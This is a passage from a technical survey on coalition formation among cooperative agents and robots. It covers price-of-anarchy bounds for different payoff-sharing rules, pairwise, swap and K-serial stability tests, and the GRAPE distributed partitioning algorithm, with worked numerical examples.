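If all ten agents are on the large task, each gets 1. An agent that left for a small task would also get 1, so no agent gains by leaving and the partition is stable with a total of 10. The best partition puts one agent on every task and earns 19, so the price of anarchy is at least 1.9. With $n$ agents, $n-1$ small tasks and a large task that pays $n$, the two totals are $n$ and $2n-1$. Their ratio is $2-1/n$, which approaches 2 as $n$ grows.

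This result also holds without the tie. If the reward for the large task is 10.01, each agent gets 1.001 there and strictly prefers to stay, and the ratio is still about 1.9.

In the proof, the crowded arrangement has the ten original agents on the large task and nine copies on the small tasks. The originals get 10 and the copies get 9, which together equal the best total. The ratio is below 2 only because there is no tenth copy.

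The payoff rule causes the loss here, because any agent could raise the total by 1 by moving to a small task. Under equal share, the only other stable partitions have nine agents on the large task and one on a small task. Their total is 11, so the price of stability is 19/11, or about 1.73. Under marginal contribution, each of the ten agents on the large task would get 0 and would leave for an empty small task. The agents would stop moving only when every task had one agent, which gives the best total of 19.

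Marginal contribution can also end up at half the optimum when agents differ in which tasks they can take. Suppose one agent can take task X or task Y, each worth 1, while another can take only X. If the first agent is on X and the second is idle, the total is 1. Neither gains by moving, because the second would add nothing to X and the first would still get 1 on Y. With the first on Y and the second on X, the total would be 2. If X were worth slightly more, the first agent would strictly prefer to stay, so again the agents would remain stuck. When rewards depend only on the number of agents on a task and have diminishing returns, this trap disappears if every agent can take every task.

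### Three ways to share a profit

*Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (Augustine, Chen and colleagues, 2010) compares three payoff rules in a setting where employees choose among companies and each company's profit depends on who works there. Profits never fall when someone joins, and they show diminishing returns, meaning an employee adds at least as much to a small team as to a larger team that contains it. The team total is the combined profit of all the companies.

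*Fair Value* games pay each employee their marginal contribution to the company. *Labor Union* games pay each employee their marginal contribution to the group of colleagues who arrived earlier and are still there, so newcomers never reduce the pay of those already in the company. *Shapley* games pay each employee their Shapley value, which is an equal share when the company's value depends only on its number of employees.

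The table applies each rule to the four agents on task A in the running example, who earn 7 together, and gives the worst-case ratios for $n$ agents.

| Game | Payoffs of four agents on A | Sum | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Value | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | at most 2 | 1 |
| Labor Union | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 7 | at most 2 | 1 |
| Shapley | 1.75 each | 7 | at most $2-1/n$ | $2-4/(n+1)$ in their example |

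The argument for the Fair Value bound is similar to the one with copies. In a stable partition, each agent gets at least what it would add to the coalition where the best partition puts it. Because of diminishing returns, the amounts that several agents would each add alone sum to at least what they would add together. The payoffs in the stable partition therefore sum to at least the best partition's total minus the stable partition's total. Under Fair Value, they also sum to no more than the stable partition's total, so the best total is at most twice the stable one.

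The Fair Value and Labor Union bounds weaken only gradually as agents become more reluctant to move. If no agent moves unless its payoff would rise by more than a fraction $\alpha$, the best total is at most $2+\alpha$ times the total the agents reach. Agents that ignore gains of up to 10 per cent therefore reach at least 1/2.1 of the best total, or about 48 per cent.

In the Shapley example of Augustine and colleagues, company 2 earns 1 as soon as anyone works there, and extra staff add nothing. At company 1, the first employee adds $1/n$ and each of the others adds $1/(n-1)$, no matter who else works there. The best partition sends the first employee to company 2 and everyone else to company 1, for a total of 2. But if they are the other way around, each employee at company 2 gets $1/(n-1)$ and would get the same by moving. With ten employees, this stable partition earns a total of 1.1.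 The best stable partition has eight people at company 2 and earns about 1.22, so the price of stability is about 1.64. The large-task game above has a slightly higher price of stability, 1.73.

The large-task game also meets the Shapley bound of $2-1/n$ exactly, and it is a counterexample to a step in the proof of that bound. Augustine and colleagues skip the case in which everyone is in one company because they take such an equilibrium to be optimal, but the equilibrium with all ten agents on the large task is not. The bound still holds, and the missing case is easy to prove for equal share. If all $n$ agents share a reward $R$, each gets $R/n$. An agent that could earn more alone elsewhere would already have left, so each agent that is elsewhere in the best partition brings in at most $R/n$ there. If all the agents are elsewhere, the total is at most $R$. Otherwise at most $n-1$ agents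 are elsewhere, and the total is at most $R+(n-1)R/n=(2-1/n)R$.

The factor of two holds for many payoff rules. Bachrach and colleagues attribute the general result to Vetta (2002), who showed that every Nash equilibrium earns at least half the optimum when returns diminish and each player gets at least its marginal contribution. Equal sharing meets the second condition because, when returns diminish, the average contribution is at least as large as the last one. The theorem of Jang and colleagues covers slightly more cases of equal sharing. For example, rewards of 4, 6 and 9 for one, two and three agents do not have diminishing returns, since the third agent adds more than the second, but the shares of 4, 3 and 3 never rise as agents join.

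### Worst cases for particular reward functions

Two is the worst value over all rewards with diminishing returns, and the exact figure for a given reward function can be much better. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, calculate it for size-only rewards that have the same shape $w$ on every task and differ only in scale. Agents may be limited in which tasks they can take. For marginal contribution and up to $n$ agents the price of anarchy is

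$$1+\max_{1\le j\le n}\;\min(j,\,n-j)\;\frac{2w(j)-w(j-1)-w(j+1)}{w(j)}.$$

The numerator is the drop in marginal contribution from the $j$th agent to the next, so the price of anarchy is high when an extra agent contributes much less than the one before it. In the example of vehicles attacking targets, with a success probability of 0.5, the first vehicle sent to a target worth 10 contributes 5 and the second contributes 2.5. The largest term is 2.5/5, at $j=1$, and the price of anarchy is 1.5. It rises to 1.8 when the success probability is 0.8, and to 2 when success is certain, because the second vehicle then contributes nothing.

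A designer can also choose a payoff rule to minimize the price of anarchy. When one agent is enough to earn a task's whole reward, equal share and marginal contribution both have a price of anarchy of 2 for large teams. The best rule lowers this to about 1.58, so a stable partition earns at least 63 per cent of the optimum. With up to ten agents and a task worth 1, this rule gives each agent about 0.42 when two are on the task and 0.25 when three are. These payoffs lie between those of marginal contribution, which are 0 in both cases, and those of equal share, which are 0.5 and 0.33.

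The improvement depends on full information. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, prove that if even one agent cannot observe another's choice, no payoff rule based on head counts can guarantee more than half the optimum in these games.

### When extra agents add more and more

With increasing returns, each additional agent on a task adds at least as much as the one before, and the factor-of-two bound no longer holds. Let $w(n)$ be the reward that $n$ agents earn on a standard task, scaled so that $w(1) = 1$. Singh and Brown show that the price of anarchy is at least $w(n)/n$ under any payoff rule based on head counts, whatever the agents can observe.

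Suppose each of $n$ agents has a private task that only it can take, and one common task is open to all. The common task yields a reward $w(k)$ when $k$ agents work on it, and a lone agent produces a reward of 1 on either kind of task. A rule that depends only on the number of agents at a task must therefore give a lone agent the same payoff on both. If all the agents are on their private tasks, none gains by moving alone to the common task. The total reward is then $n$, but all the agents together on the common task would produce $w(n)$. If $w(k) = k^2$, ten agents produce 10 out of a possible 100.

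Equal share achieves the lowest possible price, $w(n)/n$. Singh and Brown prove that a cruder rule achieves the same price. It gives an agent the task's basic value regardless of who else is there, so it requires no communication.

Marginal contribution can hold agents in a worse partition than equal share would, even though it makes the best partition stable. Suppose ten agents are on a task that pays the square of their number, 100 in all. Each agent gets its marginal contribution of 19, because the reward would fall to 81 without it. None of them gains by moving to a second task that pays 19 times as much for the same number of agents, because a lone agent there would also get 19. Yet all ten together would earn 1,900 there. Equal share pays each of the ten only 10 on the first task, so an agent would leave for the 19, and others would follow. Paccagnan and Marden's formula gives a price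 of anarchy of 19 for marginal contribution in this case, against 10 for equal share.

If a lone agent earns nothing, as on task B, there is no finite price of anarchy. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026) studies another setting outside the theorem's conditions, where agents are placed on a line and a partition is measured by its total cost instead of its reward. The price of anarchy there is unbounded in every variant except one with exactly two coalitions.

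### How large the loss is in simulations

Worst-case bounds come from games built to make the loss large, so Jang and colleagues also measured the loss in random games. They ran 100 instances, each with 12 agents and three tasks placed at random in a 1,000 m by 1,000 m square. The agents started at random points in a 250 m by 250 m square inside it. Payoffs were equal shares minus travel costs, and an agent that could not get a positive payoff stayed idle.

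The experiments used two kinds of reward. One rises to a peak at a desired number of agents and then falls. The other grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, so each extra agent adds less. The best partition for each instance came from checking every possible assignment, which is feasible only for teams this small.

Jang and colleagues report that the stable partitions were near-optimal in almost all cases and always above the bound calculated with $\lambda$. For larger teams, with 80 to 320 agents and 5 to 20 tasks, they could not check every assignment, so they calculated only the bound, which on average guaranteed at least 60 to 70 per cent of the optimum.

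The design of the experiment made good results likely. Every task rewards the first agent that arrives, so no agent has to wait for a partner. Each peaked task's desired number of agents is proportional to its peak reward, and the desired numbers add up to about the number of agents. If every task has its desired number, the total reward is the highest possible before travel costs. Every agent also gets about the same share, and an agent that moved would get less in the larger coalition it joined. The best partition is therefore stable by construction, apart from rounding and travel costs. The results are good evidence about missions with this balance between rewards and team sizes, but little evidence about missions with a task like the large one in the ten-agent game, which attracts far more agents than it needs.

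Paccagnan and Marden ran a larger test of the worst case on 100,000 random instances of the vehicle and target problem. Each instance had ten vehicles and eleven targets with random values between 0 and 1. Each vehicle had a success probability of 0.8 and could choose between two targets drawn at random from the eleven. They found the worst stable partition and the best partition in every instance by exhaustive search.

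| Payoff rule | Guaranteed share of the best total | Lowest share in 100,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 56.8% | 74.4% |
| Marginal contribution | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Rule designed for the best guarantee | 68.8% | 80.2% |

Even the worst instance scored well above the guarantee, and the rule with the best guarantee also performed best in the simulations. Random targets with diminishing returns rarely form the arrangement that a worst case requires. Neither simulation included tasks that need a minimum crew, for which losses can be arbitrarily large.

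## Testing a partition for pairwise stability

The partition (4,0) in the running example is Nash stable, but it fails a test that also covers pairs of agents, because two agents gain by moving to B together. Authors use "pairwise stable" for more than one such test, and the tests differ in what the two agents may do and in what counts as a gain for them.

### Links, joint moves and swaps

The best-known definition of pairwise stability applies to networks rather than teams. In *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, Jackson and Wolinsky (1996) study people who choose whom to link to. A network is pairwise stable if nobody would gain by cutting one of their links and no two unlinked people would agree to form one. Either person can cut a link alone, but both must consent to a new one. Two people agree to a link if one would gain and the other would not lose.

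In Jackson and Wolinsky's model of social contacts, a link has a cost for both people it joins, and people also benefit from the contacts of their contacts. Suppose that a link costs each person 1, a direct contact is worth 0.9 and a contact's contact is worth 0.81. For four people, the network with the highest total payoff, 4.26, is a star, in which one person has links to the other three. The person in the centre gets 3 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.3 and gains by cutting a link, so the star is not pairwise stable. The network without links is stable, because a first link would bring each person 0.9 and cost them 1. Stable networks can also have too many links. At the same values, Jackson and Wolinsky show that a network of 16 people with 18 links is stable. Its total payoff is about 140, while a star with 15 links would yield about 167.

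Pairwise stability tests changes to one link at a time, so it misses cases where a person would gain only by cutting two links at once. In *Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibrium in network formation*, Calvo-Armengol and Ilkilic give the exact conditions on payoffs under which this test selects the same networks as a stricter one that also covers cutting several links at once.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses a slightly different definition, under which a communication network is pairwise stable if no pair benefits jointly from adding or removing the link between them. Suppose a link raises one agent's payoff by 3 and lowers the other's by 1. Under Jackson and Wolinsky's definition, the second agent cuts the link. If "jointly" refers to the sum of the two payoffs, the link stays, because removing it would lower the sum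 by 2. The paper tests its coalitions for Nash stability and its links for pairwise stability. Bayram (2013), in *Multirobot Communication and Task Coordination*, also applies pairwise stability to the links over which robots communicate, and uses a separate method to form the coalitions that carry out tasks.

A partition is pairwise stable if it is Nash stable and no two agents can benefit by changing tasks together. The two agents may start on the same task or on different ones, and they may move to the same task or to different ones.

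A swap is a joint move in which two agents trade places. A partition is swap stable if no swap benefits the two agents who make it. Swaps leave the size of every coalition unchanged, so swap stability is a much narrower test than pairwise stability. The move that helps the agents at (4,0) is not a swap, because there is nobody on B to swap with.

### When a pair gains

Unlike a move by a single agent, a joint move can help one mover and hurt the other. Three common conditions for judging joint moves give different answers for the following payoffs.

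| Payoffs before | Payoffs after | Both gain | One gains and neither loses | The sum rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 2 | 3 and 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 2 | 5 and 1 | No | No | Yes |

Each column includes every move in the column to its left, and possibly more. A partition that is stable under the sum condition is therefore stable under the other two. The sum condition suits agents who can compensate each other, or robots for which it does not matter who receives the payoff.

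Authors use "weak" and "strong" in opposite ways when naming these conditions, so the names can mislead. Bilò, Monaco and Moscardelli (2022), in *Hedonic Games with Fixed-Size Coalitions*, define all three conditions for swaps. Amano, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Ride Allocation on a Line*, and Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2026), in *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences*, each define two. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* uses only the condition that both agents gain.

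| Source | No swap where both gain | No swap where one gains and neither loses | No swap where the sum rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilò and colleagues | Strictly swap stable | Swap stable | Swap stable under transferable utilities |
| Amano and colleagues | Weakly swap-stable | Strongly swap-stable | – |
| Deligkas and colleagues | Swap stable | Weakly swap stable | – |
| *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* | Swap stable | – | – |

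### Which payoff the two agents should compare

If both agents judge a move by the change in the team total, they always get the same number, so the three conditions agree. The pair can calculate this change without knowing the whole partition, because a joint move affects at most four tasks, the two the agents leave and the two they join. No move can raise the total of the best partition, so a pairwise stable partition always exists.

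When one agent moves alone, its marginal contribution changes by the same amount as the team total, but this may not hold when two agents move together. Suppose tasks X and Y each yield 5 regardless of how many agents work on them, while task Z yields 8 with two agents and nothing with one. With one agent on X and one on Y, the total is 10, the highest possible. If both agents move to Z, the total falls to 8, but each agent's marginal contribution rises from 5 to 8, because Z would yield nothing if either left, so both count the same 8. Under marginal contribution, the best partition therefore fails the pairwise test, and the worse one with both agents on Z passes. The two agents can avoid this error by calculating their contribution as a pair, which is the team total minus what the others would produce if both were absent. The subtracted amount is the same before and after the joint move,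 so it cancels, as it does when a single agent moves.

Under equal share, a pairwise stable partition may not exist, even if the agents are identical and rewards depend only on size. Suppose two agents choose between two tasks. Task X gives a total reward of 5 for one agent and 6 for two, and task Y gives 2 for one and 8 for two.

| Partition | Shares | Move that benefits everyone who makes it |
|---|---|---|
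| Both on X | 3 and 3 | Both move to Y and get 4 each |
| Both on Y | 4 and 4 | One moves to X and gets 5 |
| One on each | 5 on X, 2 on Y | The agent on Y moves to X and gets 3 |

The only Nash stable partition puts both agents on X, but it is not pairwise stable because the two agents would deviate together. A Nash stable partition always exists when agents are identical and rewards depend only on coalition size, but a pairwise stable one may not.

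### The test and its cost

The pairwise test starts where the Nash test ends:

1. Run the Nash test. If a single agent gains by moving, the partition is not pairwise stable.
2. Take two agents and list every way to send both of them to other tasks.
3. Calculate the payoffs after each joint move, with both agents in their new places.
4. If the two agents gain under the chosen condition, the partition is not pairwise stable. Otherwise go on to the next pair.

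In step 3, the head count at an agent's new task also depends on the other agent's move. If task $l$ has $k_l$ agents before the move, it will have $k_l+2$ if both agents join it and $k_l$ if one joins as the other leaves. If one joins and the other neither joins nor leaves, it will have $k_l+1$, as in the Nash test.

With 100 agents and 10 tasks, there are 4,950 pairs. Each pair has 10 × 10 = 100 possible placements, including its present one, so there are up to 4,950 × 99 = 490,050 alternatives to check, compared with 900 for single moves. The Nash test already covers the 18 alternatives per pair in which only one agent moves, which leaves 4,950 × 81 = 400,950 joint moves. If ten agents are on each task, a test for swaps alone has only 4,500 to check, one for each pair whose members are on different tasks.

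If agents are interchangeable, there are fewer joint moves to check, because only the tasks that the pair leaves and joins matter. Two agents from the same task have 10 possible origins and 45 combinations of destinations. Two agents from different tasks have 45 combinations of origins and 81 of destinations, which brings the total to 4,095 joint moves. Decreasing payoffs reduce this number further, and if both agents must gain, only swaps need checking. To make a joint move, the agents also have to learn each other's options and leave at the same time, which requires a protocol that single moves do not need.

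The table shows the results for the running example. Each entry for a failed test names a move that causes the failure.

| Partition (on A, on B) | Comparing the team total | Comparing equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | Fails: two agents move to B, 7 → 13 | Fails: two agents move to B, 1.75 → 4 each |
| (3,1) | Fails: one agent moves to B, 6 → 13 | Fails: one agent moves to B, 2 → 4 |
| (2,2) | Passes | Fails: one agent moves to B, 2.5 → 2.67 |
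| (1,3) | Fails: one agent moves to A, 11 → 13 | Passes |
| (0,4) | Fails: one agent moves to A, 8 → 11 | Fails: one agent moves to A, 2 → 3 |

If agents judge moves by the team total, only the best partition passes the pairwise test. Under equal share, the test rules out (4,0) but not (1,3), whose total of 11 is below the best. Two agents moving together from B to A would get 2 each instead of 2.67, and in a swap the agent leaving A would get 2.67 instead of 3. The pairwise test therefore removes the failure caused by agents moving one at a time, but not the one caused by the payoff rule.

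The pairwise test can still greatly reduce the price of anarchy. If B yields 80 instead of 8 for two or more agents, the test under equal share rules out (4,0), because two agents who moved to B would get 40 each. It leaves only (0,4), with a total of 80, so the price of anarchy falls from 12.14 to 85/80, or 1.06.

### What a swap can repair

Swaps help when agents differ. Suppose two tasks each give a reward of 10 if at least one agent is there, and two agents have different travel costs.

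| | Cost of task X | Cost of task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 4 |

If agent 1 is on X and agent 2 is on Y, each task pays 10 and the agents spend 8 in total, which leaves 12. If one agent moved alone to the other's task, its own task would be unstaffed and the total would fall to 10 − 1 − 4 = 5. Under equal share, the mover's payoff would fall from 6 to 4, so the partition is Nash stable. If the agents swap places, each task still pays 10 but the agents spend only 2 in total. The total rises to 18, and each agent's payoff rises from 6 to 9.

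If the agents are identical and rewards depend only on coalition size, a swap leaves every task with the same number of agents and the same reward, and the two agents exchange payoffs. If one gains, the other loses the same amount, so the swap does not count under any of the three conditions. Every partition is therefore swap stable, including (3,1), the worst partition in the running example.

Swaps matter again when payoffs depend only on the number of other agents but agents prefer different numbers. Deligkas and colleagues place agents on the points of a network, at most one per point. An agent's payoff depends on how many neighbouring points are occupied, and each agent may have its own preferences about that number. A swap leaves the same points occupied, so no other agent's payoff changes. If each swap benefits at least one of the two agents and harms neither, no agent's payoff ever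 falls. With $n$ agents, a payoff can take at most $n$ values, so it can rise at most $n-1$ times. Swapping therefore ends after at most $n(n-1)$ swaps, or 9,900 for 100 agents, whatever the agents' preferences. The same argument applies to coalitions, because a swap leaves every coalition's size unchanged.

When agents can move to empty points, a stable arrangement may not exist. Deligkas and colleagues show this even for two agents on a path, if one chases the other as in the run-and-chase game.

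### Coalitions of fixed size

In some settings a swap is the only possible change. Bilò and colleagues give the example of a conference dinner with as many seats as guests. Nobody can move to another table unless someone there gives up a seat, so every seating passes the Nash test.

In their model, each guest has a value for every other guest, and a guest's payoff is the sum of their values for the others at the table. Values are never negative, and they are symmetric, meaning that any two guests value each other equally. When two guests swap tables, the payoffs of their companions therefore change by the same total amount as their own, so the sum of all payoffs changes by exactly twice the change in the two guests' combined payoff. A swap that counts under any of the three conditions raises their combined payoff, and therefore the sum of all payoffs. Since there are finitely many seating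 plans, swapping must end.

The best plan is swap stable, so a swap stable plan always exists and the price of stability is 1. If every value is 0 or 1, meaning that guests are either friends or not, each swap adds at least one friendship within the tables. There are at most $n(n-1)/2$ friendships among $n$ guests, so swapping ends after at most that many swaps, or 4,950 for 100 guests. With arbitrary values, finding a stable plan is PLS-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in a large family of local search problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

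The worst stable plan depends strongly on which swaps count. The table gives the price of anarchy for $k$ tables.

| Values between guests | Both must gain | One gains and neither loses | The sum rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any values that are not negative | Unbounded | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| 0 or 1, and every guest has a friend | Unbounded | $2k-1$ | Between $2k-2+\frac{1}{k-1}$ and $2k-1$ |

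If both guests must gain from a swap, the loss can be unbounded with only three guests. Suppose guest 1 is a friend of guests 2 and 3, who do not know each other, and there is one table for two and one for one. If guests 2 and 3 share the table for two, all payoffs are 0. Guest 1 would gain by swapping with guest 2, but guest 2 would still get 0 and has no reason to agree. The best plan seats guest 1 at the table for two, for a total payoff of 2. This failure disappears if indifferent guests agree to swap.

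The next condition, under which a swap goes ahead only if neither agent loses, fails in a different way. Suppose ten guests form five pairs of friends and sit at a table for ten, while an eleventh guest, who is a friend of all of them, sits alone. Every guest at the large table gets 1, for a total of 10. Swapping the popular guest with any of them would raise the total to 26, but the guest who gave up the seat would lose 1, so the plan is stable. With 101 guests the totals are 100 and 296, and the ratio approaches $2k-1 = 3$ for two tables as the number of guests grows. In the eleven-guest example, the sum condition would allow the swap, because the popular guest gains 9 and the other loses 1. Bilò and colleagues construct other games in which the sum condition does almost as badly.

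Whether a pairwise stable partition exists depends on whether the values are symmetric. Bilò and colleagues adapt an example by Gale and Shapley in which four agents form two pairs and rank their possible partners differently.

| Pairs | Payoffs of agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Swap from which both agents gain |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 2, 3, 3, 2 | Agents 1 and 4, each from 2 to 3 |
| {1,3}, {2,4} | 3, 2, 2, 3 | Agents 2 and 3, each from 2 to 3 |
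| {1,4}, {2,3} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Any two agents from different pairs |

The swap in the first row leads to the second row, and the swap in the second row leads back to the first. There are only three ways to form two pairs, so no swap stable partition exists even if both agents must gain from a swap.

### Nash stability and swap stability do not imply each other

Amano and colleagues study passengers who share taxis along a single road. Each taxi's fare equals the distance to its last stop, and the passengers still on board split the cost of each stretch equally.

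In one example, nine passengers fill a taxi with five seats and another with four. One passenger travels a distance of 1, two travel 2 and six travel 4. The larger taxi carries both passengers with distance 2 and three with distance 4, and the smaller one carries the rest. Nobody can move alone because both taxis are full, so the partition is Nash stable. But the passenger with distance 1 pays 0.25 in the smaller taxi and would pay 0.20 in the larger one, while a passenger with distance 4 pays 1.07 in the larger taxi and would pay 1 in the smaller one. Both gain by swapping, so the partition is not swap stable. The total fare is 8 before and after the swap, the lowest possible, so the swap only shifts costs to other passengers.

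Another example has two taxis with three seats each. Passengers with distances 1, 2 and 2 fill one taxi, and two passengers with distance 4 share the other. No passenger would pay less in anyone else's place, so the partition is swap stable. It is not Nash stable, because the second taxi has a free seat and a passenger with distance 2 would pay 0.67 there instead of 0.83.

A partition can also pass both tests and still fail the pairwise one, as (4,0) does in the running example.

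### Improvements that take three agents

The pairwise test does not detect any improvement that requires three agents to move at once. Suppose each of three tasks pays 10 if at least one agent is there, and the agents have the following costs.

| | Task X | Task Y | Task Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

With agent 1 on X, agent 2 on Y and agent 3 on Z, the total is 30 − 12 = 18. If agent 1 moves to Y, agent 2 to Z and agent 3 to X, each has a cost of 1 and the total rises to 27. But if only agents 1 and 2 swap, their costs are 1 and 9, and the total falls to 16. The other two swaps also lower it to 16. Every other move by one or two agents leaves a task unstaffed, which loses 10 in reward and reduces costs by less than that. The partition is therefore pairwise stable when moves are judged by the team total, although its total is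 only two thirds of the optimum.

A task that needs at least three agents is a simpler obstacle. If the running example also had a task C that paid 30 for three or more agents and nothing for fewer, the partition with two agents on A and two on B would still be pairwise stable by the team total, because two agents on C would earn nothing. That partition earns 13, but three agents on C and one on A would earn 33. If C paid 300, the team would still get 13 out of a possible 303, so passing the pairwise test does not limit the loss either.

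### Chains of moves: K-serial stability

The test can be extended to groups of three or more agents, but the number of moves grows quickly. With 100 agents and 10 tasks, there are 161,700 groups of three, each with 999 alternative placements, for a total of more than 161 million checks.

*Accelerated K-Serial Stable Coalition for Dynamic Capture and Resource Defense* (Chen, Tang and Guo, 2023) limits this growth by considering only robots that can communicate. After one robot changes its task, one of its neighbours in the communication network may change its own, then a neighbour of that neighbour, and so on. A partition is K-serial stable if no chain of at most K such changes, starting from any robot, raises the average reward per task. Since the number of tasks is fixed, this means that no such chain raises the team's total reward.

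With K = 1, K-serial stability is Nash stability under the team total. With K = 2, it is the pairwise test for neighbouring robots, although Chen and colleagues do not use that name. The three-agent rotation above requires K = 3. When K equals the number of robots and the network is connected, a K-serially stable partition is optimal.

Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation of 100 capture robots and 20 scouts that hunt 50 intruders and protect resources. The table gives the results for one snapshot, with 20 rounds of communication for each method.

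| Test for stopping | Team's reward | Computing time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | 150 | 0.1 s | 50 |
| K = 2 | 181 | 1 s | 680 |
| K = 3 | 185 | 3 s | 9,094 |
| K = 4 | 185.2 | 20 s | 113,496 |

Most of the improvement comes from going from one robot to two. A third robot adds about 2 per cent and a fourth almost nothing, while each step multiplies the number of messages by more than 12. The comparison does not isolate the effect of K, because a different algorithm produced the Nash stable result and the search with K = 4 ran out of time before finishing. Over ten longer runs, in which robots and intruders kept moving, K = 3 did 8 per cent better than Nash stability, a smaller advantage than in the snapshot.

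Chen and colleagues got the best results by training a neural network to choose a value of K for each robot and a good starting assignment. This method reached 187 in the snapshot with 3,116 messages and beat Nash stability by 11 per cent in the longer runs. Many robots apparently gain nothing from long chains, so letting only a few search further saves most of the messages.

### Whole groups that leave, merge or split

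A partition is core stable if no group of any size could form a new coalition in which all its members would be better off. With 100 agents, there are more than $10^{30}$ possible groups. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* notes that core stability and Nash stability are generally incomparable. Core stability considers moves by groups, but only those that benefit every member of the new coalition. If an agent would gain by joining a coalition whose members would lose, that move violates Nash stability but not core stability.

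*A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation* (Apt and Witzel, 2007) uses two rules for whole coalitions instead of moves by individual agents. Several coalitions merge if the merged coalition is better than the separate ones, and a coalition splits if its parts are better than the whole. "Better" may mean a higher sum of rewards, or any other comparison that has no cycles and under which improving one part of a partition improves the whole. Each step leads to a better partition, and there are finitely many partitions, so the process always ends.

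Where it ends can depend on the order of the steps. Apt and Witzel prove that the order makes no difference if some partition has both of the following properties:

- Within each of its coalitions, any two separate groups do better together than apart.
- Any group with members from different coalitions does better if it divides along the lines of the partition.

Such a partition need not exist. Suppose three agents earn 1 each alone, any pair earns 1 in total and all three together earn 4 in total. The agents earn the most as a group of three, but any two of them would earn more apart than as a pair, so the coalition of all three lacks the first property. The properties are sufficient but not necessary, since every sequence of merges and splits in this game still ends with all three agents together.

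In the running example, the order does matter if a group that splits off may take an empty task. From (4,0), two agents can split off to B, which gives the best total of 13. Three agents can also split off, which raises the total from 7 to 11. The process then stops at (1,3), because merging would reduce the total to at most 8 and no task is empty for another split. One agent could raise the total to 13 by moving from B to A, but neither rule covers a move between existing coalitions. Apt and Witzel suggest adding such transfers, as well as swaps between parts of two coalitions.

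## Reaching a stable partition by distributed updates

Agents can use the stability tests to recognise a stable partition, but they also need a reliable way to reach one. If all agents move at the same time, they may never settle. Suppose tasks X and Y each have a fixed reward of 12, split equally among the agents on the task. Four agents start on X and get 3 each. Each would get 12 alone on Y, so all four move there and again get 3 each. Each would now get 12 alone on X, so they all move back, and the cycle repeats forever.

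Having agents move one at a time solves the problem. The first agent to leave X gets 12 on Y. A second then leaves because its share rises from 4 to 6. With two agents on each task, everyone gets 6 and would get only 4 by moving, so they stop.

Tossing a coin before moving also works when there are few agents. If each agent that wants to move does so with probability one half, the four agents have a 3 in 8 chance of reaching the even split in each round. But with 100 agents, about half of the larger group moves each round, so the groups keep returning to a split of about 67 and 33. Reaching an exact 50–50 split then usually takes thousands of rounds.

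### How GRAPE keeps one move at a time

Jang and colleagues call their method GRAPE, short for "group agent partitioning and placing event". No coordinator decides whose turn it is. Each agent keeps its own copy of the whole partition, a counter of the changes made to that copy, and a stamp, which is a random number between 0 and 1. At the start, every copy has all agents on the void task and every counter is 0. Each agent then repeats three steps:

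1. **Decide.** If the agent has not yet checked its current copy, it finds the task that would pay it most, assuming that all others stay where the copy puts them. If that task pays strictly more than its present one, the agent writes its move into the copy, adds 1 to the counter and draws a new stamp.
2. **Broadcast.** The agent sends its copy, counter and stamp to its neighbours, the agents it can contact directly, and receives theirs.
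3. **Adopt.** If a neighbour's counter is higher, or the counters are equal and the neighbour's stamp is higher, the agent replaces its own copy, counter and stamp with the neighbour's. It then has a copy that it has not checked, so it decides again in the next round.

The table follows the four agents from the example above, starting with all of them on X. Every agent can contact every other.

| Round | Agents that write a move to Y | Their stamps | Copy that everyone adopts | Agents on X and Y |
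|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.31, 0.87, 0.52, 0.14 | Agent 2's | 3 and 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 and 4 | 0.66, 0.09, 0.40 | Agent 1's | 2 and 2 |
| 3 | None | – | No change | 2 and 2 |

All four agents want to move in the first round, but only agent 2's move is kept. The other three adopt a copy of the partition in which they are still on X, which cancels their own moves.

GRAPE acts like a process with one mover at a time because each change to a copy of the partition is one agent's move, and agents adopt copies whole instead of merging them. The surviving copy therefore results from a series of single moves, each of which benefited the mover when it was made. The copies are only plans, so robots can wait until the copies agree before they travel.

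Because the counter measures only how often a copy has changed, agents can discard a stable copy for an unstable one that has changed once more, and they then continue from the unstable one. If several stable copies with equal counters remain at the end, the agents keep the one with the highest stamp. The next section proves that the process always ends if payoffs are decreasing.

The published procedure is an endless loop, so agents keep broadcasting after they have settled. An agent could work out for itself when to stop. If every agent can reach every other in at most $d$ links, a new copy takes at most $d$ rounds to reach everyone, and any objection takes about as long to come back. An agent whose copy has not changed for $2d$ rounds can conclude that the copy is final, provided all agents broadcast in step and no messages are lost.

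### Rounds and messages

With decreasing payoffs and $n$ agents, the partition becomes stable after at most $n(n+1)/2$ moves, or 5,050 for 100 agents. If every agent can contact every other, each round before the partition is stable produces a surviving move. Otherwise, agents also need rounds to pass along copies of the partition.

The number of rounds depends on the network's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two agents furthest apart. Jang and colleagues estimate that up to one diameter of rounds may pass between two moves, so the total grows at most as the diameter times $n^2$. If 100 agents form a line, the diameter is 99 and the bound is about 500,000 rounds.

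In each round, an agent compares only the tasks and the void task, so it has 11 options when there are ten tasks. Each message lists every agent's task, so an agent with four neighbours in a team of 100 sends 400 entries per round. It can cut this to 100 by contacting one neighbour per round, but information then spreads more slowly, and the bound on the number of rounds grows as $n^3$.

### The running example and tasks with a minimum crew

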